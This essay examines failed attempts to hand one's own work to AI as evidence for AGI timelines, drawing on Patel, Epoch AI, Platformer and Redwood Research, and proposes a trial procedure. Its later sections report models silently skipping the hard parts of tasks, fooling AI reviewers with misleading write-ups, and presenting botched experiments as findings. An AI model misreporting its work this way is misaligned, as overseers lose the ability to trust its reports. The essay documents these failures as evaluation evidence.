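# Failed attempts to hand one's own work to AI as evidence in forecasting

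## What a failed attempt to hand over work can show

Forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence will improve rest partly on tests, experiments and surveys, and partly on *self-delegation*, which means trying to have an AI system do a piece of one's own work and judging whether the result is usable. A lawyer does it when she asks a model to draft a contract and then decides whether she could send the draft to her client. People who follow AI often cite such attempts when they lengthen or shorten their *timelines*, their estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability. Usually that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Opinions about what AI can do sometimes change quickly. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with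 AGI timelines in 2026?*, had reversed his view two months later.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, described a much-discussed failure in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). He reported that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to make small post-production tools for the show, built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. He asked the models to tidy automatically generated transcripts the way a person would, to find clips worth posting on social media, and sometimes to write an essay with him, passage by passage. Because these are short, self-contained jobs that take in text and produce text, he thought they should be exactly the kind of work language models do well. He rated the models 5 out of 10, which he called impressive, and said the experience had lengthened his timelines for AGI.

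Patel attributes the failure to models not learning on the job. A human editor notices small things over months, remembers what the audience liked and gets better. A model begins each session with the abilities it had when its training ended. The user can keep rewriting its standing instructions, but Patel found that this produced far less improvement than he sees in employees. He compares rewriting the instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one, who has never played.

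His best evidence came from the essays. The model's suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next one could be good. By the end of the session, it had lost what it had picked up about his style. He doubts that written summaries of past sessions can preserve this, and he repeated the point in August 2026 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. The missing ability is usually called "continual learning". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with him about its importance, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more hopeful that a solution is near.

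### Four questions behind one failure

"AI failed at my work" can be a claim about what the model can do at its best, what an ordinary practitioner can get from it, whether anyone would adopt it, or when it will replace the worker. People easily confuse these claims. Patel's transcripts are a good case for separating them, because his account supports a different conclusion about each.

On the model's best performance, the transcripts are weak evidence of a limit. Patel himself wrote that Claude 4 Opus, a leading model of the time, "can technically rewrite autogenerated transcripts for me". More generally, success and failure are lopsided here. One clean success shows that the ability exists. One failure shows that a particular model, with particular instructions and tools, fell short of one person's *acceptance standard*, the rule for what counts as usable output. (Ideally the person fixes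 that rule before the attempt. Patel published a mark out of ten and no pass line.)

*Elicitation* means getting the best performance a model is capable of, through prompts, tools, context and budget, and a user who does it poorly will get worse work than the model could have done. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation, which measures AI capabilities, does this by trying a new model on a small practice set of tasks and fixing spurious failures before the scored run. Elicitation also includes choosing a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, checks and repeated attempts. One scaffold is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which among other things condenses a long session into a summary so that the model can keep working. Someone who had given the model two hundred of Patel's transcripts, each before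 and after a human edit, might have got an 8 out of 10, but the reported failure doesn't show whether they would have.

Patel's failed attempt is much better evidence about what an ordinary practitioner could get from AI in mid-2025. He was keen, knew the work very well and put in far more time than most people would. If he ended at 5 out of 10, a podcaster with one free afternoon probably did no better. He is still only one user. Miessler's *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* attributes the result to a "skill issue", but a forecast about typical users has to account for how skilled they typically are.

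A story in Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* shows that what a specialist could get AI to do can differ from what AI does in ordinary work. A biologist told Patel that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel replies that nobody gains by building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. Both can be right, since the biologist may still have to classify the dots herself even if a specialist could easily train a model to do it.

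A practitioner may also gain from a model that fails the handover. *Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with AI than without it, and a claim of uplift should specify the kind, such as speed or the value of what the person produces. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at the research institute, guessed when pressed that AI made him twice as fast at building tests of AI. A half-good transcript could save an editor an hour, or add an hour of corrections. Patel's mark out of ten does not distinguish these cases. A *randomised trial* would, because chance decides who works with AI, or on which tasks, and the experimenter compares the results. Patel could toss a coin for each episode to decide whether his editor starts from the model's draft, and then compare the editing hours.

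Whether people adopt a model depends on its price, the work of checking its output, and the harm a missed mistake would do, as well as on its ability. Patel still hires a human for the transcripts. People disagree about what this shows. Many explain the modest use of AI in firms by saying that any technology spreads slowly, which Patel calls "cope". He argues that if models were like skilled people on a server, firms would take them on faster than they hire staff. A model could read a company's whole message archive in minutes, and a firm copying a model it had already vetted would avoid the risk of a bad hire. On this view, a refusal to adopt models is evidence that they lack ability.

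That inference has to take into account that adoption has a threshold. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that when a model's work meets most of an employer's requirements, a person still has to find and repair the rest, so the employer does not hand the work over. Adoption can change abruptly once a model crosses the threshold. They dropped one simple chart-making task from their tests because a model now produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. An employer's refusal to hand over work doesn't show whether the model is just below the threshold or far from it. That difference matters a great deal to a forecaster, and 5 out of 10 is a poor guide to which was true for Patel.

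A transcript shows even less about whether AI will replace the worker. Patel's editors also learn what excites him and what holds his audience, and he keeps them largely because they improve. He guessed in 2025 that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even though AI would take over many tasks. Anson Ho, a researcher who tried to hand over three of his own tasks in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), gives a reason why even a successful attempt may not mean AI can replace the worker. If a model becomes better than the staff at writing questions for a podcast, the hard part of the job moves to asking good follow-ups during the recording, which nobody had listed as a separate task. In polling cited in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), people who use AI at work still mostly use it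 for part of a task, which is consistent with this view.

So we can't predict from a bad transcript alone when AI will replace an editor. We can do so only if whatever made the transcript bad also affects the rest of the job, as Patel claims AI's inability to learn does. His longer timelines therefore depend much more on that diagnosis than on the score of 5 out of 10.

### Why forecasters look beyond benchmarks

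The obvious alternative to one man's transcripts is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks and scoring method that anyone can use to compare models. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions that are too hard to answer with a web search alone.

What goes into such a test depends largely on cost. Developers want to run it automatically, quickly and often, so they favour clean tasks with definite answers. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, compares this to searching under the streetlight. His main example is GDPval, OpenAI's attempt to cover realistic tasks from across the American economy. He estimates that paying experts to do the tasks for comparison cost about $700,000 on its own (1,320 tasks at seven hours each, at $75 an hour). Models matched the experts soon after its release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted.

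Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's work on benchmarks, mostly blames how people read the scores rather than the tests themselves. On the Epoch AI podcast he noted that GDPval supplies the documents a model needs and asks for a document back, while an employee works in a much messier setting. High scores should therefore lead people to expect that models can do self-contained assignments of that sort, and in his experience models have become much better at them. Adamczewski had more doubts about the tests. If someone had told him in 2020 that a model would answer half of GPQA correctly, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than followed, and he suspects that no test can capture long, messy work. Burnham's advice is sound for anyone reading a score today, but Adamczewski's surprise is a reason to expect that high scores on the next benchmark will also have less economic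 effect than people predict, however carefully its designers choose the tasks.

The measure that forecasters cite most in this debate has the same problem. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's tasks, most of them in software. As METR (2026) clarified, this is a measure of how much human labour a model can replace, not how long it can run unattended. It also depends on which humans are used for comparison. METR gives its tasks to skilled people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Patel was comparing models with editors who had been learning his preferences for a long time. Both measurements could be correct if a model matched the newcomer but did much worse than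 the editor.

Hong and colleagues add that designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier models rather than people, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. The gap was still there in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Six days later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of that index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

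It may also be getting harder to write tests for the remaining gap. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a practitioner's account of the same model, Mollick (2026) judges it "almost" AGI and says that its weak spots are hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors. A marking scheme can only penalise faults that somebody has described, but an editor can reject a transcript and work out why afterwards.

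### The case for benchmarks

Nobody can repeat Patel's hundred hours. His 5 out of 10 depended on his prompts, patience and taste that month, and it has no fixed relation to another user's score. Benchmarks have little or none of this problem. When Epoch AI compared its own GPQA results for leading models with the developers' published scores, it found no statistically significant difference for any of them. METR runs each model six times on every task. Evaluators can give a new model the same test as the old one, under the same conditions, within days or weeks of its release, and no single user's habits affect the result.

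Scores on different benchmarks are also correlated, even across subjects that seem unrelated, which suggests that they measure something broader than the tasks themselves. Epoch AI offers two explanations: models may have an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, or companies may simply buy training data for every field at once. The difference matters to someone handing over their own work, because under the second explanation a high average score is weak evidence of how well AI will do a chore for which no company has bought data. Tidying the transcripts of one podcast could easily be such a chore.

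Even a benchmark that overstates what models can do can be a good guide to how fast they improve. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) contains a simple version of this argument. Models do worse on real work than on tests, but this "messiness tax" may be constant, so that a model that handles tasks of length *H* on the benchmark handles tasks of length *cH* in practice, where *c* is a fixed fraction below one. If *H* doubles every *d* months, real work then lags the benchmark by *d* × log₂(1/*c*) months and improves at the same pace. With a doubling time of six months, close to the rate Ho assumes, and *c* as low as one eighth, the lag is three doublings, or a year and a half. For tasks in which a model must operate a computer by sight, Ho cites horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, with about the same growth rate. The same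 formula gives a lag of roughly three years. Someone who watched a model fail at such a task would have seen a real limitation, but could still have inferred far too long a timeline from it.

This reasoning depends on whether *c* stays constant, and Patel in effect denies that it does. He holds that models become more impressive at the pace that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower pace that people with long timelines predict. If real work needs an ability that the tests don't measure, such as learning an employer's preferences over six months, usefulness will not follow rising scores at a fixed delay. A single failed attempt can't show whether the model lacks such an ability or is just behind by a constant *c*. Repeating the same attempt on successive models can start to show which, because if *c* is constant, the failures should diminish on a predictable schedule.

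Burnham told the Epoch AI podcast that if someone practically wants a task done, and half a day of elicitation does not get a model to do it, then "there's absolutely, today, a benchmark there". To turn his own failure with transcripts into a benchmark, Patel would have to save the raw files, the instructions and an edited version he was happy with, and write down what he would accept.

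## Running a trial on your own work

Trying a few tasks, with notes good enough for somebody to repeat the attempt, can take an afternoon, while building a benchmark out of one's own failures takes more effort than most people will spend. Anson Ho, who tried to hand over three of his own tasks, ended his account for Epoch AI by inviting economists, lawyers and mathematicians to do the same. He suggests picking three tasks you do regularly, letting a model attempt them, writing down how far it got and what stopped it, and forecasting when that obstacle will go away. The longer procedure below includes some choices Ho made but didn't list, and adds a few precautions.

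### The procedure

1. Choose tasks that fill real working time, and write down roughly how many hours a month each one takes. Without that figure, nobody can tell later how much a success matters. Ho took work that Epoch AI's staff had actually done and favoured tasks that need long planning, creativity or taste, because he expected AI to find them hard. That is a good way to look for limits. To estimate how much of a job a model could take over, the list needs the dull and easy tasks as well.

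2. Fix the acceptance standard before the model produces anything. Ho asked whether he would use the output in practice. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the question is whether a client would accept the work. Someone who reads the output first can easily settle on a standard that it happens to meet or, if their own job is at stake, one that it happens to miss.

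3. Set a budget of time and money. Ho allowed 30 to 60 minutes per task, because that was how he used AI in an ordinary week. A bigger budget brings the result closer to the model's best. For short tasks, the user's time is the main cost. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and paid $75 for 63 runs, or about $1.20 each.

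4. Decide how much feedback to allow. A trial without feedback tests whether the model can work unattended, but employees rarely face that test themselves. Ho allowed two rounds of comments on an article because his own drafts get comments from colleagues. The limit is important. Without one, the user can go on correcting until the user has written the article.

5. Record every intervention, including restarts, reworded instructions and files supplied twice. Record the exact model and the date too. Professional testers of Claude Fable 5 could not readily tell whether they were getting that model or a weaker one under the same name, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

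6. Note where the attempt broke. "The article was bad" gives a forecaster nothing to work with, whereas "it left out some of the survey questions" does. Keep breakdowns in the plumbing, such as an expired login, apart from errors of judgement, because an hour's work may fix the first kind for good.

7. Write a dated forecast: a probability of success by a fixed date, and a median, the date by which success seems as likely as not. State how much feedback the forecast assumes. Anyone can check such a forecast later, which is not true of "AI is years away from doing this".

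8. Repeat the trial with later models, using the same files, instructions and standard, and run each task more than once. Kryukov and Petrov have 21 tasks, so their 63 runs come to three per task. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 runs and passed 20 of the tasks at least once. Three of its five failures must therefore belong to the one task it never passed, and the other two to tasks that it managed on another try. One run per task could not have separated the two cases.

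### Three tasks at Epoch AI

Ho published his results on 6 February 2026. His first task was to rebuild the public web page for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. The model has more than forty parameters, which visitors can change to see graphs of economic growth. Ho asked Claude Code for a copy as good as the original, and gave it the academic paper, the live page with its documentation, descriptions of the graphs and the range of each parameter.

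Claude Code quickly produced a working website that looked respectable, but many of its numbers were badly wrong. In the main scenario, growth in world output was far below the real model's figure and followed a strange path, starting at around 5 to 6%, falling to 3% as automation increased, and returning to 5 to 6% near full automation. The copy also lacked a mode for comparing different parameter settings. Ho could spot the wrong numbers because he had the original to compare them with. Someone who had asked for a new economic model would have received an equally convincing page with nothing to check it against.

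Ho gave a 10% chance that a model would match the live version on its first try by the end of 2026, and put even odds at late 2027 or early 2028. He started from METR's time horizon, then about six hours, and expected it to double twice during the year, to "about a day". He guessed that the website would take a person who knew the paper several days. METR counts working time, so six hours doubled twice is 24 working hours, or three working days. If Ho's "several days" were also working days, the trend alone would bring the task close to even odds by December. His 10% has to rest mostly on his other reasons, which are that the underlying calculation is numerically unstable and that some bugs appear only when many people try odd things on the site.

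The second task was an article for Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho had already written one on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, and he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write the same article. He gave it the idea, the survey questions, the outcomes and all the results, along with links to recent articles as a guide to style. The first draft had no graphs or links to sources, omitted some of the survey questions, and explained the forecasters' mistakes with claims the data did not support.

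Ho then gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments of a sentence or two each. Claude added the graphs and links but introduced new faults, including labels in the wrong part of a graph and unexplained terms, and many inaccuracies remained. The result was readable, but it had so many small errors that he preferred to rewrite the article from scratch. That is a useful threshold for failure, because a draft that takes longer to fix than to rewrite saves no time.

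He put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 5%, with a median of late 2028 or early 2029, both assuming the model gets two rounds of comments. This time he had no trend to extrapolate. Claude struggled more with data analysis, graphs and not knowing his preferences than with prose, and he expected all of these to improve fast. But he thought AI companies had less reason to work on writing, because it is hard to score and pays less than code. He counted about 350,000 writing jobs in the United States, with median pay of roughly $70,000, against 1.7 million software engineers at $133,000. The real gap is probably smaller, since official counts of writers leave out the lawyers, analysts and managers who write for much of the day.

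The third task sounds the easiest. Ho regularly spends about two hours moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, which sends out the newsletter. He first tried Claude with its Chrome extension. It opened the File menu but reported that nothing had opened. It then failed to select the whole text and began copying it block by block. After a restart it did worse, scrolling through the document and reading it from screenshots.

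Ho gave up and switched to ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which did copy the main text to Substack. But it didn't use Substack's footnote feature, and it left out some of the footnotes and made up the rest. Invented footnotes are worse than missing ones, because an editor notices a gap much sooner than a plausible false reference. At one point the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

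He gave a 10% chance that AI would succeed at this task, perhaps very slowly, by the end of 2026, and a median of mid-2028. Models have since become much better at operating a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of this kind of work, at roughly 40 minutes per task. This is a strong reason to try the transfer again, though the score is an average over other people's tasks and can't show whether the footnotes would stay intact.

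Ho finds writing an article much easier than building the website, yet he expects AI to take longer to learn to write articles. He connects this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Anyone planning a trial should therefore be wary of leaving out tasks because they seem trivial.

### A reporter's agent, and then her editor's

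In *The reporter who tried to replace herself with a bot* (February 2026), Ella Markianos described an attempt with far more preparation. At Platformer, a technology newsletter, she helps write a regular section that explains a news story and collects prominent people's posts about it. She spent 20 hours building an agent on Claude to write that section, and gave it a style guide, many examples and special search instructions. She then connected it to the newsletter's chat server and gave it the assignment that her editor, Casey Newton, had just given her.

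The first draft never arrived, because the agent asked for a file it already had and then ran out of paid credit. The second left out important information because the agent skipped every link marked in Platformer's database as already used in a draft. The third impressed both Markianos and the colleague who shares the section with her, and it included relevant posts she had not found.

The next day Markianos gave Newton two versions of the section, one by the staff and one by the agent, and he correctly guessed which was which. She thinks he could tell from the commentary, because she had written three dry sentences and the agent had written seven earnest ones. Strict rules about sources had stopped the agent from inventing facts, as it did early on, but it still sometimes linked a true claim to an article that did not support it. Further instructions could make its work worse. When she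 asked it to be concise, it left out the roundup of posts entirely, and after that she sometimes withheld criticism for fear of disrupting the system.

That same week Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Markianos ran it in the agent she had built for Opus 4.5. Both models wrote a version of the same item, and she had the file names and times disguised before she compared them. The version that turned out to be the new model's was clearly better. It followed her instructions more closely, had a livelier style and used three of the quotations she had picked herself. She would still have cut about half of it, and she warned against judging a model on one day's test.

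Almost six months later, she tried the harder task of building an agent on Claude Fable 5 to do Newton's job. According to Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, she gave it nearly six years of posts, every edit Newton had made to her articles, and almost a year of the team's private chat. Claude turned the archive into a detailed style guide. Its first column, on layoffs at Microsoft, dwelt on the wording of the company's statement. After she had it compare the column with real ones and revise its guidelines, its arguments became more concrete.

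Newton accepted the finished agent's first pitch, but the agent broke down partway through writing, as the first one had. "After some help", it produced a column on a White House framework for AI safety that the reporter thought was pretty good. It could use much more instruction and background than its predecessor without getting confused, and its prose was less formulaic, although the reporter did not find the improvement "night-and-day".

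The agent made about one factual error in every two columns, which she considered not much worse than a human writer. An editor can't know in advance which column contains the error, so every claim in both needs checking. The agent's editing was weaker. Roughly 70% of its comments on her drafts were unhelpful, compared with about 5% of Newton's. It once objected to her calling an angry post a "dunk". The agent therefore failed as a replacement for her editor, but its comments came so fast that she thought the useful 30% worth having, and she planned to use AI for some of the editing she had relied on Newton for.

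### What the two designs can measure

Ho's standard is the better one for a forecast, because whether Newton can pick out the machine's version doesn't establish whether he would print it. An editor might recognise a machine's draft by its length but publish it after a trim, or fail to recognise one that contains a bad link. In the second trial, the reporter judged the column herself, and Platformer put it in a public Google document for curious readers. The decision not to run the column in the newsletter is weak evidence about whether it met Platformer's standard, since Platformer may have had other reasons.

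Platformer's trials are stronger than Ho's in the effort put into them. Twenty hours is at least twenty times as long as Ho spent on any task, and good instructions improved the results more than Markianos expected. Ho's failures are evidence of what a busy, fairly experienced user gets from AI, and he says others might get more.

The two trials differed as much in context as in effort. Ho gave Claude a few links as a guide to style, while the second Platformer agent had an archive too large for a new employee to read in a month. More context is not always better, as the forgotten roundup in February shows, but models seem to have become able to use more of it between the two trials. A repeat should therefore start with the old material, to see what the new model adds, and only then try a richer set.

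Platformer's most informative result about repeating a trial is the small one from comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, because only the model changed. Between February and the summer, the model, the task and the material all changed, and the reporter had learned how to build agents. The editor's agent was better, but nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from Claude.

Hong and colleagues later expanded Ho's trial, removing some of these weaknesses. They gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch AI's work and marked the output against the criteria the organisation would use to judge an employee. According to *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire, and one attempt without human help. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised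 every output if an employee had submitted it.

The models may have met the easier items, so scoring 65% doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the work. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. The marking scheme is useful because it can show progress even while the verdict is still a failure, and Hong could repeat the test on newer models within a month. A drawback of the rule against help is that it excludes the two rounds of comments that Ho allowed, which are closer to the feedback a junior writer would get in an office.

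### Three ways to spoil a trial

If the standard for passing is loose, work that only looks good can pass. The Center for AI Safety compared bathroom designs by AI models, which had to deliver a 3D model as well as pictures. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Anyone who judged only the picture would have passed the work. Similarly, in tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The remedy is to open the files and check some numbers whose correct values are already known.

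A task whose answer is already online causes a different problem, because the model may find or remember the answer. Ho had already published the article he asked Claude to write, so he told the model to read only the recent articles he had linked. He admitted that there was probably a smarter way. The GATE website was a better-protected task because Epoch AI had shared the code with only a handful of people. Ho's article will be harder to use again, since later models may have read it in training and a good draft in 2027 could partly come from memory. Markianos avoided this problem by giving the agent an assignment on the day she received it. The safest trial uses a task that the person has not yet done, and the person writes their own version separately.

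The third danger is that a person helps the model without reporting it. In February, Markianos reported that she had bought the credit and worked out why the agent had skipped the links. Readers can discount these problems because they were technical. The help behind the later column could have been a restart or a new outline, and those support very different conclusions. If a person supplied the outline, the column is not evidence that the model can find an angle, which is much of a columnist's job. Unreported help makes a model look more independent than it is, so a forecast based on that work will be too early.

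The opposite mistake is to stop an attempt that might have recovered. Ho had good reason to watch the publish button, but someone repeating his transfer could use a test account with no subscribers and let the model run to the end.

### Why finishing the tasks does not finish the job

Ho's latest median is early 2029, but he does not expect to lose his job then. One reason is that the three tasks are only part of his job, and he had not looked for the hardest ones. The other is that when a model takes over one part of the work, people spend their time on whichever part is now the bottleneck, as in his podcast example.

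Ho points out that AI's abilities are so uneven that people are bad at guessing which task it will fail at next, and they tend to discover a new bottleneck only when they run into it. So forecasts like "this job is just writing articles, and AI will write articles by 2029" will usually come out too early. He tentatively thinks bottlenecks can keep shifting for a surprisingly long time, but not forever. He expects his days to look much the same for a year or two, and AI to take over large parts of his work between 2027 and 2029. He expects his job to last a handful of years after that, with his time spent managing AIs, handling their odd weaknesses and choosing what to work on.

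Whether this comforts the worker depends on which tasks are left. Markianos expects reporters to keep their sources, their scoops and their presence at events. But she enjoys reading long computer science papers and writing about them, and she worries that AI journalism would become mostly networking. She also argues for continuing to write first drafts herself, even if a model could do it acceptably, because she works out what she thinks by drafting. Her list of tasks included "write the first draft" but not "form a view", though she had been doing both at once.

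A person who repeats a trial should rerun the old tasks and also draw up a new task list from a recent calendar. If last year's tasks no longer appear but the working week is as full as before, the new entries show where the bottleneck is now.

### A record form

Here is the form filled in for Ho's article. The last row is a suggestion for the next attempt.

| Entry | Ho's newsletter article |
|---|---|
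| Task | Write an article on how well people forecast AI progress in 2025 |
| Working time | A regular part of his job; he gives no hours |
| Model and date | Claude Opus 4.5; results published 6 February 2026 |
| Context supplied | Survey questions, outcomes and results; links to recent articles for style |
| Answer already online? | Yes; Ho told the model not to read other articles |
| Acceptance standard | Good enough that Ho would use it |
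| Budget | 30 to 60 minutes; he gives no cost |
| Feedback allowed | Two rounds |
| Interventions | About forty comments of one or two sentences |
| Result | Failure: he would rather rewrite it from scratch |
| Where it broke | First draft: no graphs or links, missing survey questions, unsupported claims. Final draft: stilted prose, inaccuracies, faulty graphs, unexplained terms |
| Forecast | 5% by the end of 2026; 50% by late 2028 or early 2029, with two rounds of comments |
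| Next attempt | A newer model under the same limits, on this article and on one that nobody has written yet; three runs of each |

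## Telling the model's limits from the user's

Ho's record shows where Claude's newsletter article fell short, but not why. Claude's first draft had no graphs. Perhaps the brief never asked for any, Claude had no way to draw them, or it can't tell when a reader needs one. Claude added graphs to the next draft after Ho commented, so it must have been able to draw them. To choose between the other two explanations, Ho could send the same brief to a competent freelance writer who has never worked for Epoch AI. If her draft has no graphs either, the brief is at fault. If she includes them unprompted, the model missed something that a newcomer would have seen.

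Most failed attempts have several possible causes, only one of which is a real limit of the model, and each cause calls for a different rerun.

| Possible cause | Rerun that tests it | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prompt | Someone skilled with models rewrites the instructions but adds no facts | The output becomes usable |
| Missing context | Add the files, examples and past corrections that a colleague would have | Errors that an outsider would make disappear |
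| Poor scaffold | Use software that keeps a task list, runs checks and starts a fresh reviewer | The model completes steps it had skipped, or repairs its own errors |
| No access to a needed tool | Supply the tool, or do the blocked step by hand and let the model continue | The rest of the task goes well |
| Too small a budget | Allow ten times the running time, or several attempts | Results keep improving as spending rises |
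| Older model | Run the same files and instructions on the newest model | The new model passes |
| Unstated standard | Give the same brief to a competent human stranger | The stranger's work fails for the same reasons |
| Real limit of the model | Fix everything above at once | The model still fails at the same point on every run, although the stranger passes |

Changing one thing at a time can mislead, because a failure often has two causes. If a model lacks both the data and a usable brief, it will still fail when the user fixes only one of them. There are seven things to fix before the last row, so testing every combination would take 2⁷ = 128 set-ups. Starting with all seven fixed takes far fewer set-ups. If the model still fails, that one set-up is good evidence of a limit. If it succeeds, the user can undo the fixes one at a time, in seven more set-ups, to see which of them brings the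 failure back.

A skilled user can ruin the test by supplying the answer. For Ho's article, the user can fairly tell the model to plot the forecasts against the outcomes, but explaining why the forecasters were wrong gives the model the analysis it was supposed to produce. The human stranger will probably ask questions about things missing from the brief, and the model should get the answers too. Such gaps are more likely in one's own work than in a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that METR's test tasks tend to need no outside context, while real tasks are hard to separate from the work around them.

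Ho's attempt to move an article to Substack may have hit a real limit of the model. Claude opened the File menu and reported that nothing had opened. METR gives poor perception as one reason models do much worse when they have to operate a computer by sight. To test this, Ho could export the article as a file and let the model work on the text directly. If the footnotes came through intact, the trouble was working through the screen. If the model still invented some of them, it has a second weakness that better perception won't fix.

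### Greenblatt's attempts to automate research

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked through several of these causes in spring 2026 while trying to hand over small experimental projects in AI safety to Claude Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6.

The first obstacle looked like inability on the model's part. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes an attempt to have Opus 4.5 reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" (a model that has learned that A is B often can't answer that B is A) and test some variations. The model was told that it was working autonomously and should be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts, typically the harder ones, and didn't mention the gaps in its final report.

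Simply asking the model whether it had completed the full instructions was informative, because it typically told Greenblatt at once that it had not. The timing was another clue, since Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Opus 4.6 has a context of 1 million tokens (fragments of words), compared with 200,000 for Opus 4.5, and tended to stop early only after about 500,000 to 700,000, so stopping early was much less of a problem.

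Greenblatt got around much of the model's tendency to skip work by using better prompts and an orchestrator, a program that splits a project into parts and assigns them to copies of the model. So the skipped work was not a limit on what the model could do. It would also be odd to blame him, since he had asked for thoroughness. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded models for leaving out parts where they might visibly fail. Ordinary users will run into this default, though specialists can partly undo it. In April 2026 he estimated a 70% or so chance that within a year the problem would be much rarer, or at least no longer among the main obstacles.

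Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers, which helped, but not reliably. Misleading write-ups sometimes convinced a reviewer that the work was finished, occasionally even when he had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the model cheated could achieve less and still look better. Anyone who adds an AI reviewer to a rerun should still check the result another way.

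Once the model was finishing its tasks, poor judgement became the main obstacle. It made somewhat bad choices or treated a result as good when it wasn't. Even so, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering) reports that the system completed fairly straightforward pieces of projects that would take a person without AI between a day and a few weeks. Greenblatt often compensated for bad judgement by making the system do the project much more thoroughly, which led to a lot of low-value work.

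This is better evidence of a limit than Patel's transcripts or Ho's article, because Greenblatt had already dealt with several rival explanations. It is still one person's assessment, and some failures had mixed causes. He also gave the system a hard AI research problem, which was to improve something others had already optimised well. He thinks it made between a few days' and a bit over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing among them, which looks like a real limit. It also wasted time waiting for experiments to finish, which he thought better prompting could easily improve.

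### Tasks that a model can check for itself

The same system did far better on some much larger jobs. Greenblatt gave it two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work, with guidance that took him an hour or two to write. He estimates that it did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, the software it wrote matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features. The code was low quality, and he had to remind the system of its priorities and nudge it to keep going. This falls short of a completed handover, but it is far more work than a few weeks of research.

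Both projects took little work to check and needed few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on such software tasks to be about 4 times longer than on METR's suite. He now thinks it is around 20 times longer and considers a factor well above 100 plausible. For a model with a six-hour horizon on METR's tasks, a factor of 4 means three working days and a factor of 20 means three working weeks. His estimate for the best public models on 1 March 2026 was higher still, between a month and several years, provided the model could spend about as much as a human would cost.

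METR's tasks are mostly software too, so the subject doesn't explain the gap. Greenblatt attributes it to tests, which let the model find and repair its mistakes. The model writes tests for its program, runs them, changes the code where they fail and runs them again. A bad decision leads to another round of this loop, whereas on other tasks it might ruin the whole project. Several copies of the model can also write tests separately, so a misunderstanding by one copy does less harm. If a model can always notice and repair its errors, the length of the task matters less and less, and Greenblatt expects each doubling of the horizon to come more easily than the one before.

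Easy checks also help earlier, in training, because developers can use them to reward correct work. But Greenblatt thinks the larger advantage comes when the model can run the check itself while it works. He thinks the gap is wide between tasks the model can check itself and tasks only the developer can easily check, and narrower between the latter and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He also considered whether METR had failed to get the best out of the models. He thinks better scaffolds might help moderately on METR's suite, but that most of the gap comes from the tasks, where models run into real limits.

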